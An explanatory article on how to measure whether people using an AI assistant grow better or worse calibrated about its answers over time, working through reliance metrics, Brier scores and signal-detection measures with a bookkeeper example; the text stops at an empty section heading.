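# Measuring whether an AI assistant leaves its users better or worse calibrated over time

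## What does it mean for users to be well calibrated about an assistant?

Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who is 70 percent confident in each of a hundred judgments gets about seventy of them right. The idea comes from research on forecasting and human judgment, and it now also applies to how people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of what these assistants produce is wrong, and the errors tend to read as fluently as the rest. People who use an assistant for months form habits about which answers to accept, which to check and how confident to feel afterwards. Those habits can get better or worse, and neither the user nor the company that runs the assistant can easily tell which is happening.

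Consider a bookkeeper who puts tax questions to an assistant every week for six months. She can be right or wrong about four separate things:

1. How often the assistant is right on a given kind of question. She may think it gets sales tax right 95 percent of the time when the true figure is 80.
2. Which particular answers to accept. Today's answer about a van lease is either sound or unsound, and the overall rate does not tell her which.
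3. How sure to be of a final answer that she reached with help. Here the confidence is about the finished tax return, after her own checks and corrections.
4. How well she would do alone, and how much the assistant helps.

Users can learn how often an assistant is right without getting better at telling which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a bookkeeper has learned that the assistant is right on 80 percent of her sales-tax questions, so she rejects one answer in five. If she chooses them at random, then out of a hundred answers she can expect to reject 16 good ones and 4 bad ones, and the other 16 errors still go into the books. She could also learn to spot an invented regulation at a glance but still believe that the assistant is right 95 percent of the time.

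*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) separately measured how far people's confidence in a model's answers differed from the answers' accuracy and how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The 301 participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even where the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The models, including GPT-3.5, are long out of date, but the distinction between the two measures still holds.

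Users can do better work with an assistant and still overestimate how well they did. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people logic problems in the style of the American law-school admission test. According to Koch's (2026) summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, those with the assistant in the first study (246 participants) scored about 3 points above a baseline norm but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Strong and weak performers overestimated themselves by similar amounts. The study did not follow anyone over months, so it cannot show whether the gap grows.

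Users also need to judge how much an assistant's help is worth. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people on small tasks such as sums and short edits. In one study, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take and others did them. The predicted time for working alone was 99 seconds, and the actual time was 93.7. With AI, the predicted time was 43.3 seconds and the actual time was 86.2. The expected saving was therefore 55.7 seconds, but the actual saving was 7.5. These were judgments about time, not about whether an answer was correct, but they show that people can know their own speed well and still greatly overestimate how much an assistant adds to it.

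### Trust, reliance and their failures

Much of the vocabulary predates chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. It treated trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that the machine will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, so the bookkeeper relies on the assistant when she acts on its output or hands it a task.

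Trust influences how much people rely on a system but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because using it takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on systems they do not much trust when they have no choice (Raees and Papangelis, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026), as a bookkeeper with a midnight filing deadline might. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire scores correlated only moderately with how often they followed the system's advice (r = 0.425), which leaves about four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Some of that is presumably measurement noise, but a company that surveys its users about trust still learns rather little about how they use the assistant's answers.

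Users can rely on an assistant too much or too little. Over-reliance means accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong, or when it is worse than what the user would have done alone. The choice between these two criteria is disputed, and we return to it later. Under-reliance means rejecting, or never seeking, output that was right and would have helped. Lee and See give an old example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

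Under-reliance often has more to do with users' opinion of themselves than with the assistant. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes reliance as users weighing their confidence in the system against their confidence in themselves. Koch cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to turn down advice they should have taken.

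Appropriate reliance means telling an assistant's good output from its bad output and accepting only the good. A user who accepts everything from a very accurate assistant will seldom go wrong, but as Raees and Papangelis observe, she is merely complying, and she would accept everything from a bad assistant too.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as occurring even when contrary evidence is available. It is one of several causes of over-reliance. The bookkeeper might, without any automation bias, carefully check an answer against an outdated government web page and accept a mistake.

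### Dependence and loss of skill

Most adults depend on a calculator to divide 4,176 by 29, and many could no longer do the long division reliably. They are still almost perfectly calibrated about the calculator, because they expect a right answer, get one, and know they would struggle without it.

So neither heavy use nor a lost skill is evidence of poor calibration. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, distinguishes dependence from over-reliance. Dependence there means building a tool into one's routine because it is useful, which can be a sensible adaptation, while over-reliance concerns how people evaluate and act on the tool's output. *Brainrot* (2026) uses over-reliance to mean excessive delegation at the expense of one's own capabilities, which is closer to what the software study calls dependence. Because the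 two meanings differ, a finding about over-reliance in one sense is not evidence about over-reliance in the other.

People's self-knowledge can also stay accurate whether or not their skill changes. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a final test. On average they slightly underestimated themselves, by 0.93 items in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with an ordinary AI assistant. The differences across the five conditions were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore showed no sign that AI had made people worse at judging their own ability, though a null result does not prove that the groups were equal.

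*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) raises a reasonable objection to the calculator comparison. It argues that losing mental arithmetic is tolerable because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. Language models are less reliable across the range of tasks people give them, and the abilities at risk include critical reasoning. This is mainly an argument that lost skill matters in its own right, but it also suggests how lost skill could damage calibration later. A bookkeeper who has forgotten the depreciation rules, for example, is less able to check the assistant's next answer.

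### When is reliance excessive?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems with an awareness that people tend towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced". However, researchers do not agree on what "over-reliance" covers.

On one view, a user over-relies whenever she accepts wrong output. Raees and Papangelis found this approach in 10 of the 22 experimental papers they reviewed. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, defend the narrower view that a user over-relies only when she follows advice on a problem she would have solved more effectively on her own. The two views differ when user and assistant are both wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe how three schools of measurement classify a user who starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and ends up wrong.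 One school records over-reliance, another records "detrimental reliance", and the third excludes the case.

The bookkeeper may also get questions she cannot judge. For example, a client who has inherited a share in a Portuguese vineyard wants to know how a tax treaty treats the income. The bookkeeper knows nothing about treaties, so when the assistant gives her a clear, plausible but wrong answer, she uses it.

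If accepting wrong output is enough to count as over-reliance, a user can over-rely even when the assistant had a good record on similar questions and nothing marked this answer as suspect. It is hard to say what she did badly in that case. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates the problem with two identical loan applications. The AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, so accepting the advice counts as appropriate once and inappropriate once, although nobody could have told the cases apart. The paper proposes judging the user's strategy instead, so that accepting advice is appropriate when the AI is expected to do better than the person. If a person is right 60 percent of the time and an AI 99.999 percent, an unsure person should defer to the AI, and deferring was the right choice even on the rare occasion when the AI errs.

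On the narrower view, the bookkeeper did not over-rely, because alone she would only have guessed. This seems fairer to her, but it also means that the less a person knows, the harder it is for her to over-rely, and a complete novice can hardly do so at all. Guessing was also not her only alternative, because she could have looked up the treaty or called a specialist. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) gives its simulated users three options: solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify. If the sum was large and checking was easy, accepting the treaty answer without verifying it may well have been a mistake.

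*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a more formal definition of reliance, meant to resolve a contradiction in the usual practice. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the AI too little. Yet when researchers look for the source of the lost performance, they mostly find people accepting wrong advice, which counts as following it too much. The paper defines reliance as the rate at which people follow the AI when they disagree with it, and compares this with the rate that an ideally rational decision-maker would choose given the same information. It counts failing to pick the right cases in which to follow the AI as a separate loss. This removes the contradiction, but the definition assumes that the person has her own prediction to compare with the AI's,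 and the bookkeeper has none on the treaty question.

The bookkeeper does have a degree of confidence in the answer. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether the output of a reliable AI should replace a user's own reasons or be weighed along with them, and favours weighing. The bookkeeper has little to weigh besides the assistant's record on similar questions, so her confidence should be based on that record. If the assistant is right on 80 percent of treaty questions and she tells the client that she is certain, she is overconfident, even if the answer is correct. We can judge this without defining over-reliance, whereas a count of over-reliance is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes all the wrong answers that users accepted or only those they would have avoided alone.

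*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. For such uses, Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at outcomes, such as whether the user achieved her goal, sometimes days or weeks later. Outcomes may be the best available substitute for a correct answer, but a good outcome can follow bad advice.

### Why time matters

Over six months the user, the assistant and the questions all change. The bookkeeper may learn some tax law, fall out of practice, or tire of checking. The company may replace the underlying model. Suppose the assistant got one in four depreciation questions wrong in January but only one in fifty by June. If she still expects one answer in four to be wrong, her calibration has worsened even though her expectation hasn't changed. If she starts asking harder questions because the early answers were good, the share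 of wrong answers she receives can rise even as the model improves. She needs, among other things, what Lee and See called "temporal specificity", meaning that a person's trust follows changes in what the machine can do.

Using an assistant may not be enough to make people well calibrated about it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people held five conversations with an assistant. Their reliance came to reflect its accuracy only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. Yu and colleagues found that people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5 percent of later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for people who had worked alone. Those who had used AI also became more mistaken about how much time it saved. Both sets of experiments were short, and Raees and Papangelis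 report that few studies have followed how reliance develops over time.

Time also complicates the dispute about definitions. The bookkeeper might accept ten wrong answers in January, all on questions she could have got right herself, and ten more in June. If by June she has forgotten so much that she would have got those ten wrong alone, a count of accepted errors shows no change, while a count of the errors she would have avoided alone shows her over-reliance falling from ten to zero because she has become worse at her job.

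## Which measures show calibration improving or worsening?

The bookkeeper's habits looked stable or improving depending on which errors one counted, and researchers have not agreed on how to count them. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases, got 729 results and kept the 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Sixteen of these reported how often people's final decisions were right, 13 reported an over-reliance rate and 8 an under-reliance rate. Eight asked people how confident they were, but the review's list of objective measures includes no score for whether that confidence was justified.

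A company could also ask its users how much they trust the assistant, and ask again six months later. In *Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues (2025) tested which ways of measuring trust detect a change. In their online experiment, 228 people made stock-market investments with a simulated AI system. The researchers compared single questions, full questionnaires and trust games, in which people show their trust by what they put at stake. Only the questionnaires detected changes in trust, while the games tracked changes in reliance. A one-question pop-up may therefore miss a shift in attitude. Even a sensitive questionnaire doesn't show whether the shift was justified, since more trust is an improvement only if the assistant deserves it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people with higher trust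 scores made somewhat less use of the evidence behind the AI's advice (r = -0.29).

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The crudest behavioural measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = decisions that match the assistant's answer / all decisions

The agreement rate counts coincidental agreement as reliance. Suppose a bookkeeper answers yes-or-no tax questions without looking at the assistant's answers. If she and the assistant are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 68 percent of questions (64 percent where both are right and 4 percent where both are wrong). If both improve to 95 percent, they will agree on 90.5 percent. Her agreement rate will have risen by 22.5 points even though she never relied on the assistant.

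To remove the coincidences, experimenters ask for the person's own answer first, then show the assistant's answer and allow a revision. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used some version of this procedure. It makes the switch fraction possible:

switch fraction = times the person changes to the assistant's answer / times the two disagreed at first

The switch fraction measures influence but doesn't account for who was right. If a bookkeeper disagrees with the assistant 20 times and switches to its answer 10 times, her switch fraction is one half, whether the assistant was right all ten of those times or wrong all ten.

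For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the assistant's figure:

weight of advice = (final estimate - initial estimate) / (assistant's figure - initial estimate)

If she first estimates a client's business mileage at 6,000, the assistant says 10,000 and she settles on 9,000, the weight of advice is 0.75. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down in their appendix, so ignoring the advice produces a division by zero instead of a score of 0.) Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice doesn't account for whether the advice was good. It can also take extreme values when the first estimate is close to the advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar before and after seeing advice from a language model. Someone who moves from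 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544 gets a weight of -69.3, and the researchers dropped such values.

The measured rate of reliance depends on how far people must move towards the advice for it to count. In one study, people relied on the advice in 79.7 percent of trials if any movement counted, 60.7 percent if they had to move more than halfway, and 32.7 percent if they had to adopt the advice almost entirely. A company that changed its cut-off between two reports could therefore show a large change in reliance even if users behaved identically.

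### Separating right output from wrong

A more useful approach is to calculate acceptance separately for right and wrong output:

H = right answers accepted / all right answers

F = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

If accepting any wrong answer counts as over-reliance, F is the over-reliance rate and 1 - H is the under-reliance rate. The over-reliance formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix instead divides by all initial disagreements, whether the assistant was right or wrong. When the assistant improves, fewer disagreements involve wrong advice, so this rate can fall even if the user is as likely as before to accept a wrong answer.

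H and F are hard to interpret separately, because both rise when a person becomes more willing to accept any advice and fall when she becomes warier. Bo and colleagues tested three changes to a model's advice on law-school reasoning questions: adding a disclaimer, highlighting words the model was unsure about, and leaving out the final answer. Highlighting words and leaving out the answer both led people to reject more wrong advice. People also tended to follow less of the right advice, although that drop was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer clearly improved the balance between following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and only on the reasoning questions.

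A single score of "appropriate reliance", which combines how often people follow right advice with how often they override wrong advice, hides whether they have become better at telling the two apart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but they had about the same effect on how often people followed right advice as on how often they followed wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance. When most advice is right, people can raise a combined score just by accepting more advice, right or wrong, and the paper warns against reading its result as better recognition of errors.

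Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a stricter pair of measures. With yes-or-no questions there are eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, each of them right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the advice matches the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether she then relied on the AI or on herself. They use the rest to calculate:

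relative AI reliance = times she switches to right advice / times she was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times she keeps her right answer / times she was right at first and the advice was wrong

A perfect score is 100 percent on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. People who saw the verdict without an explanation scored 29.6 percent on relative AI reliance and 71.9 percent on relative self-reliance.

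People who saw no explanations followed right advice 30 percent of the time and wrong advice 28 percent of the time. Whether the advice was right made almost no difference to them, and they mostly stuck with their first answer. It is therefore hard to agree with Schemmer and colleagues, who took the 72 percent rate of resisting wrong advice as a sign that people could recognise it. The group that saw explanations did a little better, following 39 percent of right advice and 31 percent of wrong advice. Bo and colleagues divide the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice to get the appropriate reliance ratio, where 1 means that people follow both equally often. The ratio is about 1.05 for the group without explanations and 1.27 for the group with them.

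This pair of measures has two weaknesses over months of ordinary use. First, the bookkeeper often asks the assistant before forming a view, so there is no first answer to record. Second, relative self-reliance covers only questions she would have got right alone. As she forgets tax law, the questions that still qualify are mostly easy ones, so her score can rise. The narrower count of over-reliance has the same flaw.

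### Scoring confidence

So far we have treated each decision as yes or no. A calibration curve also uses the person's confidence. For each finished answer, the bookkeeper states the probability that it is right. We then group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. If the bookkeeper is well calibrated, the two are equal in every group, so all the points lie on the plot's diagonal.

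Suppose a user completes 100 answers with the assistant's help and 80 are right. She was certain of 50, and 45 of those were right. She was 80 percent sure of the other 50, and 35 of those were right. She is overconfident by ten percentage points in both groups. A colleague who also gets 80 right says he is 80 percent sure of every answer, so he is perfectly calibrated. Judged by a calibration curve alone, he does better than she does, even though only her confidence helps a client tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

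The curve also needs a lot of data. With 20 answers in a group and a true rate of 80 percent, the observed share is typically off by about nine points by chance alone.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, combines the two qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

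Brier score = average of (p - o)²

Lower is better. When we group the answers by stated confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error - resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared difference between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's share right and the overall share right, so it is large when the person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Both averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty is the overall share right multiplied by the overall share wrong, so it does not depend on the person's confidence.

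The bookkeeper has a calibration error of 0.01, a resolution of 0.01 and an uncertainty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which gives a Brier score of 0.16. Her colleague has the same uncertainty but zero calibration error and zero resolution, so he also scores 0.16. Only the separate components show that she needs to lower her confidence by ten points, while he needs to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is much harder.

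The total Brier score is also a poor guide to change over time. Suppose a better assistant raises the share of right answers to 95 percent and the colleague now says "95 percent" every time. His score improves from 0.16 to 0.0475 entirely because the uncertainty term falls, although he is no better than before at picking out a wrong answer. If a company published falling Brier scores for its users after a model update, the drop would mostly reflect the improved model. Resolution is also hard to compare over time, because it can never exceed uncertainty, which shrinks when nearly every answer is right.

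Experiments rarely collect confidence in a form that allows these calculations. Bo and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the advice. In some conditions, confidence rose more when people wrongly followed or rejected the model's advice than when they chose correctly. That is a worrying result from a session of about ten minutes, but the ratings can't be turned into a calibration curve because a 4 doesn't correspond to any particular probability of being right.

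### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory can distinguish a user who has become better at spotting errors from one who has only become more or less willing to accept answers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI output in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and other researchers have since used it for advice in general.

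The theory assumes that each answer gives the user some impression of quality. Right answers look better on average than wrong ones, but the two overlap, so some wrong answers look better than some right ones. The user accepts every answer that looks better than a certain threshold. If impressions of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, we can recover both the distance between the curves and the position of the threshold from H and F:

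discrimination: d' = z(H) - z(F)

acceptance threshold: c = -(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d' of zero means the user accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A c of zero lies midway between the two curves. A negative c means she accepts readily, and a positive c means she tends to reject.

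*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied these formulas to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the person and the AI disagreed, people adopted right advice 34 percent of the time and wrong advice 20 percent of the time. Those averages correspond to a d' of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6, which means people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and had a strong tendency to reject both.

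People rejected 80 percent of the AI's wrong advice, but they would have been right more often if they had always followed the AI. Out of every 100 cases, they disagreed with the AI in about 34, and the AI was right in 21 of those. By choosing when to follow it, people were right in 17 or 18. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were too poor at telling right advice from wrong and also took too little advice, and that the best threshold for accepting advice depends on how accurate the person and the AI each are.

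The formula for d' breaks down when a user accepts all or none of the wrong answers, because z is then infinite. This happens often when there are few errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) recommends a standard correction that adds one half to the count of accepted answers and one to the total. A user who accepts five wrong answers out of five then gets an F of 5.5/6, or 92 percent. The paper also advises estimating d' over several tasks, since a handful of errors gives little information about any user.

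Averaging over users can mislead as well. If one user accepts 90 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones, and another accepts 40 percent and 10 percent, each has a d' of 1.03. Averaging their rates first gives 65 and 35 percent, which lowers d' to 0.77. So if users' thresholds for accepting answers diverge, a d' calculated from pooled data will fall even if no user has become worse at spotting errors.

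The third difficulty is that d' depends on the assistant as well as the user. A new model may stop making obvious mistakes and make only subtle ones. The same user's d' would then fall even though she had lost no skill, and if it stayed level, she would have improved.

### How a better assistant changes the verdict

In month 1 the assistant is right 80 percent of the time, and the bookkeeper accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. By month 6 the company has updated the model, and the assistant is now right 95 percent of the time. She accepts 98 percent of its right answers and 85 percent of its wrong ones.

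Month 1: d' = 1.282 - 0.253 = 1.03, and c = -(1.282 + 0.253)/2 = -0.77

Month 6: d' = 2.054 - 1.036 = 1.02, and c = -(2.054 + 1.036)/2 = -1.55

Her discrimination has hardly changed, but her threshold for accepting answers has dropped a long way. Over-reliance (F), the share of wrong answers she accepts, rose from 60 percent in month 1 to 85 percent in month 6, which taken alone suggests that her habits got much worse. But she would seem to have improved if we counted only accepted errors, which fell from 12 per 100 answers (60 percent of 20) to about 4 (85 percent of 5) because the assistant made fewer errors.

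To judge the change we need to know where her threshold ought to be. In the model above, an answer of apparent quality x is exp(d' × x) times as likely to come from the right group as from the wrong one, if we measure x from the midpoint between the two curves. She should accept when that ratio exceeds

beta = (share of answers wrong / share right) × (cost of a wrong acceptance / cost of a wrong rejection)

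and taking logarithms gives the best threshold as ln(beta)/d'. Peh and colleagues give a fuller version of beta that also credits the value of right decisions. (Their labels run the other way, because in their test a hit is an error caught.) They describe over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. On that definition nobody can diagnose over-reliance without knowing what the mistakes cost.

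Suppose first that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. Beta is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in month 1 and 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 in month 6, and the best thresholds are -1.35 and -2.89. Her thresholds were -0.77 and -1.55, so she was too strict both times. In month 6, she would do best to accept nearly everything, including 99 percent of the wrong answers, because errors are so rare that her attempts to catch them mostly reject good answers. She makes 6.15 mistakes per 100 answers that month, counting both kinds, and would make 5 if she accepted everything.

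If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, beta becomes 2.5 in month 1 and 0.53 in month 6, and the best thresholds are +0.89 and -0.63. This ratio is more realistic for a tax return, where rejecting a right answer means a few minutes of looking things up and accepting a wrong one may mean a penalty. By this standard, she was too lenient in both months. In month 1 she should have accepted only about 35 percent of right answers and 8 percent of wrong ones.

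When the assistant improves, the best threshold falls under either penalty, so a falling threshold does not show that a user has become careless. We can separate the user's contribution from the assistant's by applying her habits from each month to each version of the assistant. The figures are per 100 answers, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong rejection.

| Assistant | Her habits | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total cost, equal costs | Total cost, wrong acceptance costs 10 |
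|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% right | Month 1 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 128 |
| 80% right | Month 6 | 17 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 171.6 |
| 95% right | Month 1 | 3 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 39.5 |
| 95% right | Month 6 | 4.25 | 1.9 | 6.15 | 44.4 |

If both kinds of error count equally, the better model alone would have cut her total from 20 to 12.5, and her greater willingness to accept answers cut it further to 6.15. If accepting a wrong answer counts ten times as much as rejecting a right one, the better model alone would have cut the total from 128 to 39.5, but her new habits raised it to 44.4. Under this second weighting, she is still much better off than in month 1, but only because the model improved.

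With the 95 percent assistant, her new habits are better than her old ones as long as a wrong acceptance does less than about six times as much harm as a wrong rejection. With the 80 percent assistant, that limit would be about 1.3 times. So whether the change in her behaviour is sensible depends partly on which assistant she uses. These comparisons assume that she would accept the same share of each assistant's errors, which may be false if the newer one's errors are harder to see.

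The distance between a user's threshold and the best one can be misleading. At equal costs, a perfectly placed threshold would have saved her 1.5 units of cost in month 1 and only 1.2 in month 6, even though she went from 0.58 too strict to 1.35 too strict. Guo and colleagues argue for measuring in payoffs for this reason. They measure the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom by calculating how much an ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to follow it exactly as often as the real person does. A company with mostly casual users rarely knows the costs, but it could report its verdict for several cost ratios and say at which ratio the verdict changes.

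### Why chat assistants strain these measures

Researchers developed most of these measures for systems that give one short answer to one question. Fourteen of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used yes-or-no decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the measures break down with language models. The problem becomes clear when the bookkeeper's task is more open-ended than answering a tax question.

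Suppose she wants to write to a client about a late-filing penalty. She asks for a draft, changes the tone, adds some facts, asks whether the client could appeal, and after eight messages has a letter that is partly hers. There was no single moment when she accepted or rejected anything. The assistant may have influenced her most in its first reply, by treating the penalty as something to appeal rather than pay. The letter is also only partly right, with the correct deadline but the wrong amount, and its tone is a matter of taste. Competent accountants might disagree about whether she should encourage an appeal at all. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a model may argue for both sides of a decision, or a user may accept its argument but reject its recommendation, and an agreement rate can't capture either case.

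They propose several substitutes, some of which could reveal more about calibration than others. For long exchanges and mixed output, they suggest tracking how much of the assistant's text users adopt from turn to turn, using edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another) or similarity of meaning. These measure how much users rely on the assistant, and they have the same weakness as the agreement rate. If the draft gives the penalty as 1,200 and the bookkeeper corrects it to 2,100, she has changed two characters in a letter of perhaps 2,000. By edit distance she adopted 99.9 percent of the draft, although she caught the one error that mattered. If she rewrites every sentence but keeps the wrong amount, edit distance will show that she adopted little of the draft.

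Their suggestion of measuring acceptance component by component is more promising, because it makes it possible to measure H and F again. Peh and colleagues are developing a similar test for employers, in which they divide a text into true and unsupported statements and record which ones the person corrects. They include true statements that sound surprising, so that a person who distrusts everything gets a poor score. So far they have tried their scoring only on simulated test-takers, and they have a commercial interest in the test. The method also works poorly for omissions. If the letter doesn't mention that the client can pay in instalments, the bookkeeper has no statement to reject.

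For tasks with no agreed right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by outcomes. Relying on the model and achieving one's goal counts as appropriate reliance. Relying on it and failing counts as over-reliance, and failing without it counts as under-reliance if the user could have succeeded only by relying on it. This measures something users care about. But a client may rely on the model for a letter and lose an appeal that no letter could have won, and the definition would still record over-reliance. If users bring harder problems as the months pass, failures and recorded over-reliance will become more common, whatever has happened to users' judgment. Identifying under-reliance also requires knowing what would have happened if the user had relied on the model.

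A user's own predictions may be more useful. If the bookkeeper says the appeal has a 70 percent chance of succeeding, we can score that forecast when the decision arrives, without having to settle whether appealing was the right advice. Her confidence is about the result of the appeal, so it doesn't directly measure anything about the assistant, but comparing forecasts she makes with and without its help would show whether it makes her more realistic or less so.

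Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend tracking whether users verify output, for instance by clicking on sources. They suggest that little checking combined with heavy reliance may signal over-reliance. But the amount of checking is ambiguous because, as the worked example shows, a sensible user checks less when the assistant improves. A more informative measure is whether users check wrong answers more often than right ones. This measures discrimination as before, with "left unchecked" in place of "accepted", and it works even when the user never formally accepts anything.

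Finally, they propose a different kind of calibration curve, which plots how often users rely on the model against how often it is correct. Being on the diagonal, where the two percentages match, is not a sign of good judgment. A bookkeeper whose assistant is right 80 percent of the time could land exactly on it by rejecting one answer in five at random. She would then make 32 mistakes per 100 answers, compared with 20 if she accepted everything. The curve is still useful for showing whether people rely more on the model in areas where it is stronger.

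The paper argues for these measures but reports no trial of them. For the letter to the client, component-by-component acceptance and selective checking come closest to measuring whether the bookkeeper can tell good output from bad. Both require someone to establish which parts of the output were wrong, so neither helps with advice that competent people disagree about.

### Matching the measure to the kind of calibration

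The bookkeeper's beliefs about general accuracy, including her own, can be scored by the difference between her estimate and the true figure. She estimated that the assistant was 95 percent accurate on sales tax when it was 80 percent accurate, so her estimate was 15 points too high. If a new model raises the assistant's accuracy to 95 percent, her error falls to zero even though her belief hasn't changed. Any measure in the table therefore needs a record of the assistant's accuracy at the time.

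| What the user may be right or wrong about | Best measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How often the assistant is right on a kind of question | Estimated accuracy minus actual accuracy, for each kind of question | Whether the estimate moved when the accuracy did |
| Which particular answers to accept | d', and the cost of the gap between the user's threshold and the best one | The assistant's accuracy and the assumed costs |
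| How sure to be of a final answer reached with help | Calibration curve, and the Brier score split into its parts | The share of final answers that were right |
| How well she would do alone, and how much the assistant helps | Predicted minus actual unaided score, and predicted minus actual gain from help | The unaided score itself, since skill can change while self-knowledge stays accurate |

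## How readily do people accept wrong advice from machines?

Measuring over-reliance requires wrong advice, and a good assistant may not give much. Experimenters therefore usually plant errors and count how many people follow them, nearly always within a single session.

Automation bias first drew attention in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", terms researchers still use. In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed the failure to check a machine's output to a problem of attention, and found that people skip the check most often when they are mentally overloaded. Doctors were accepting wrong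 advice from machines long before chatbots. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted mistaken diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites work from 2015 on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and work from 2019 which found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's on structured tasks. Given both findings, there is little reason to expect a single answer to how readily people accept a machine's advice.

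### Doctors given wrong readings

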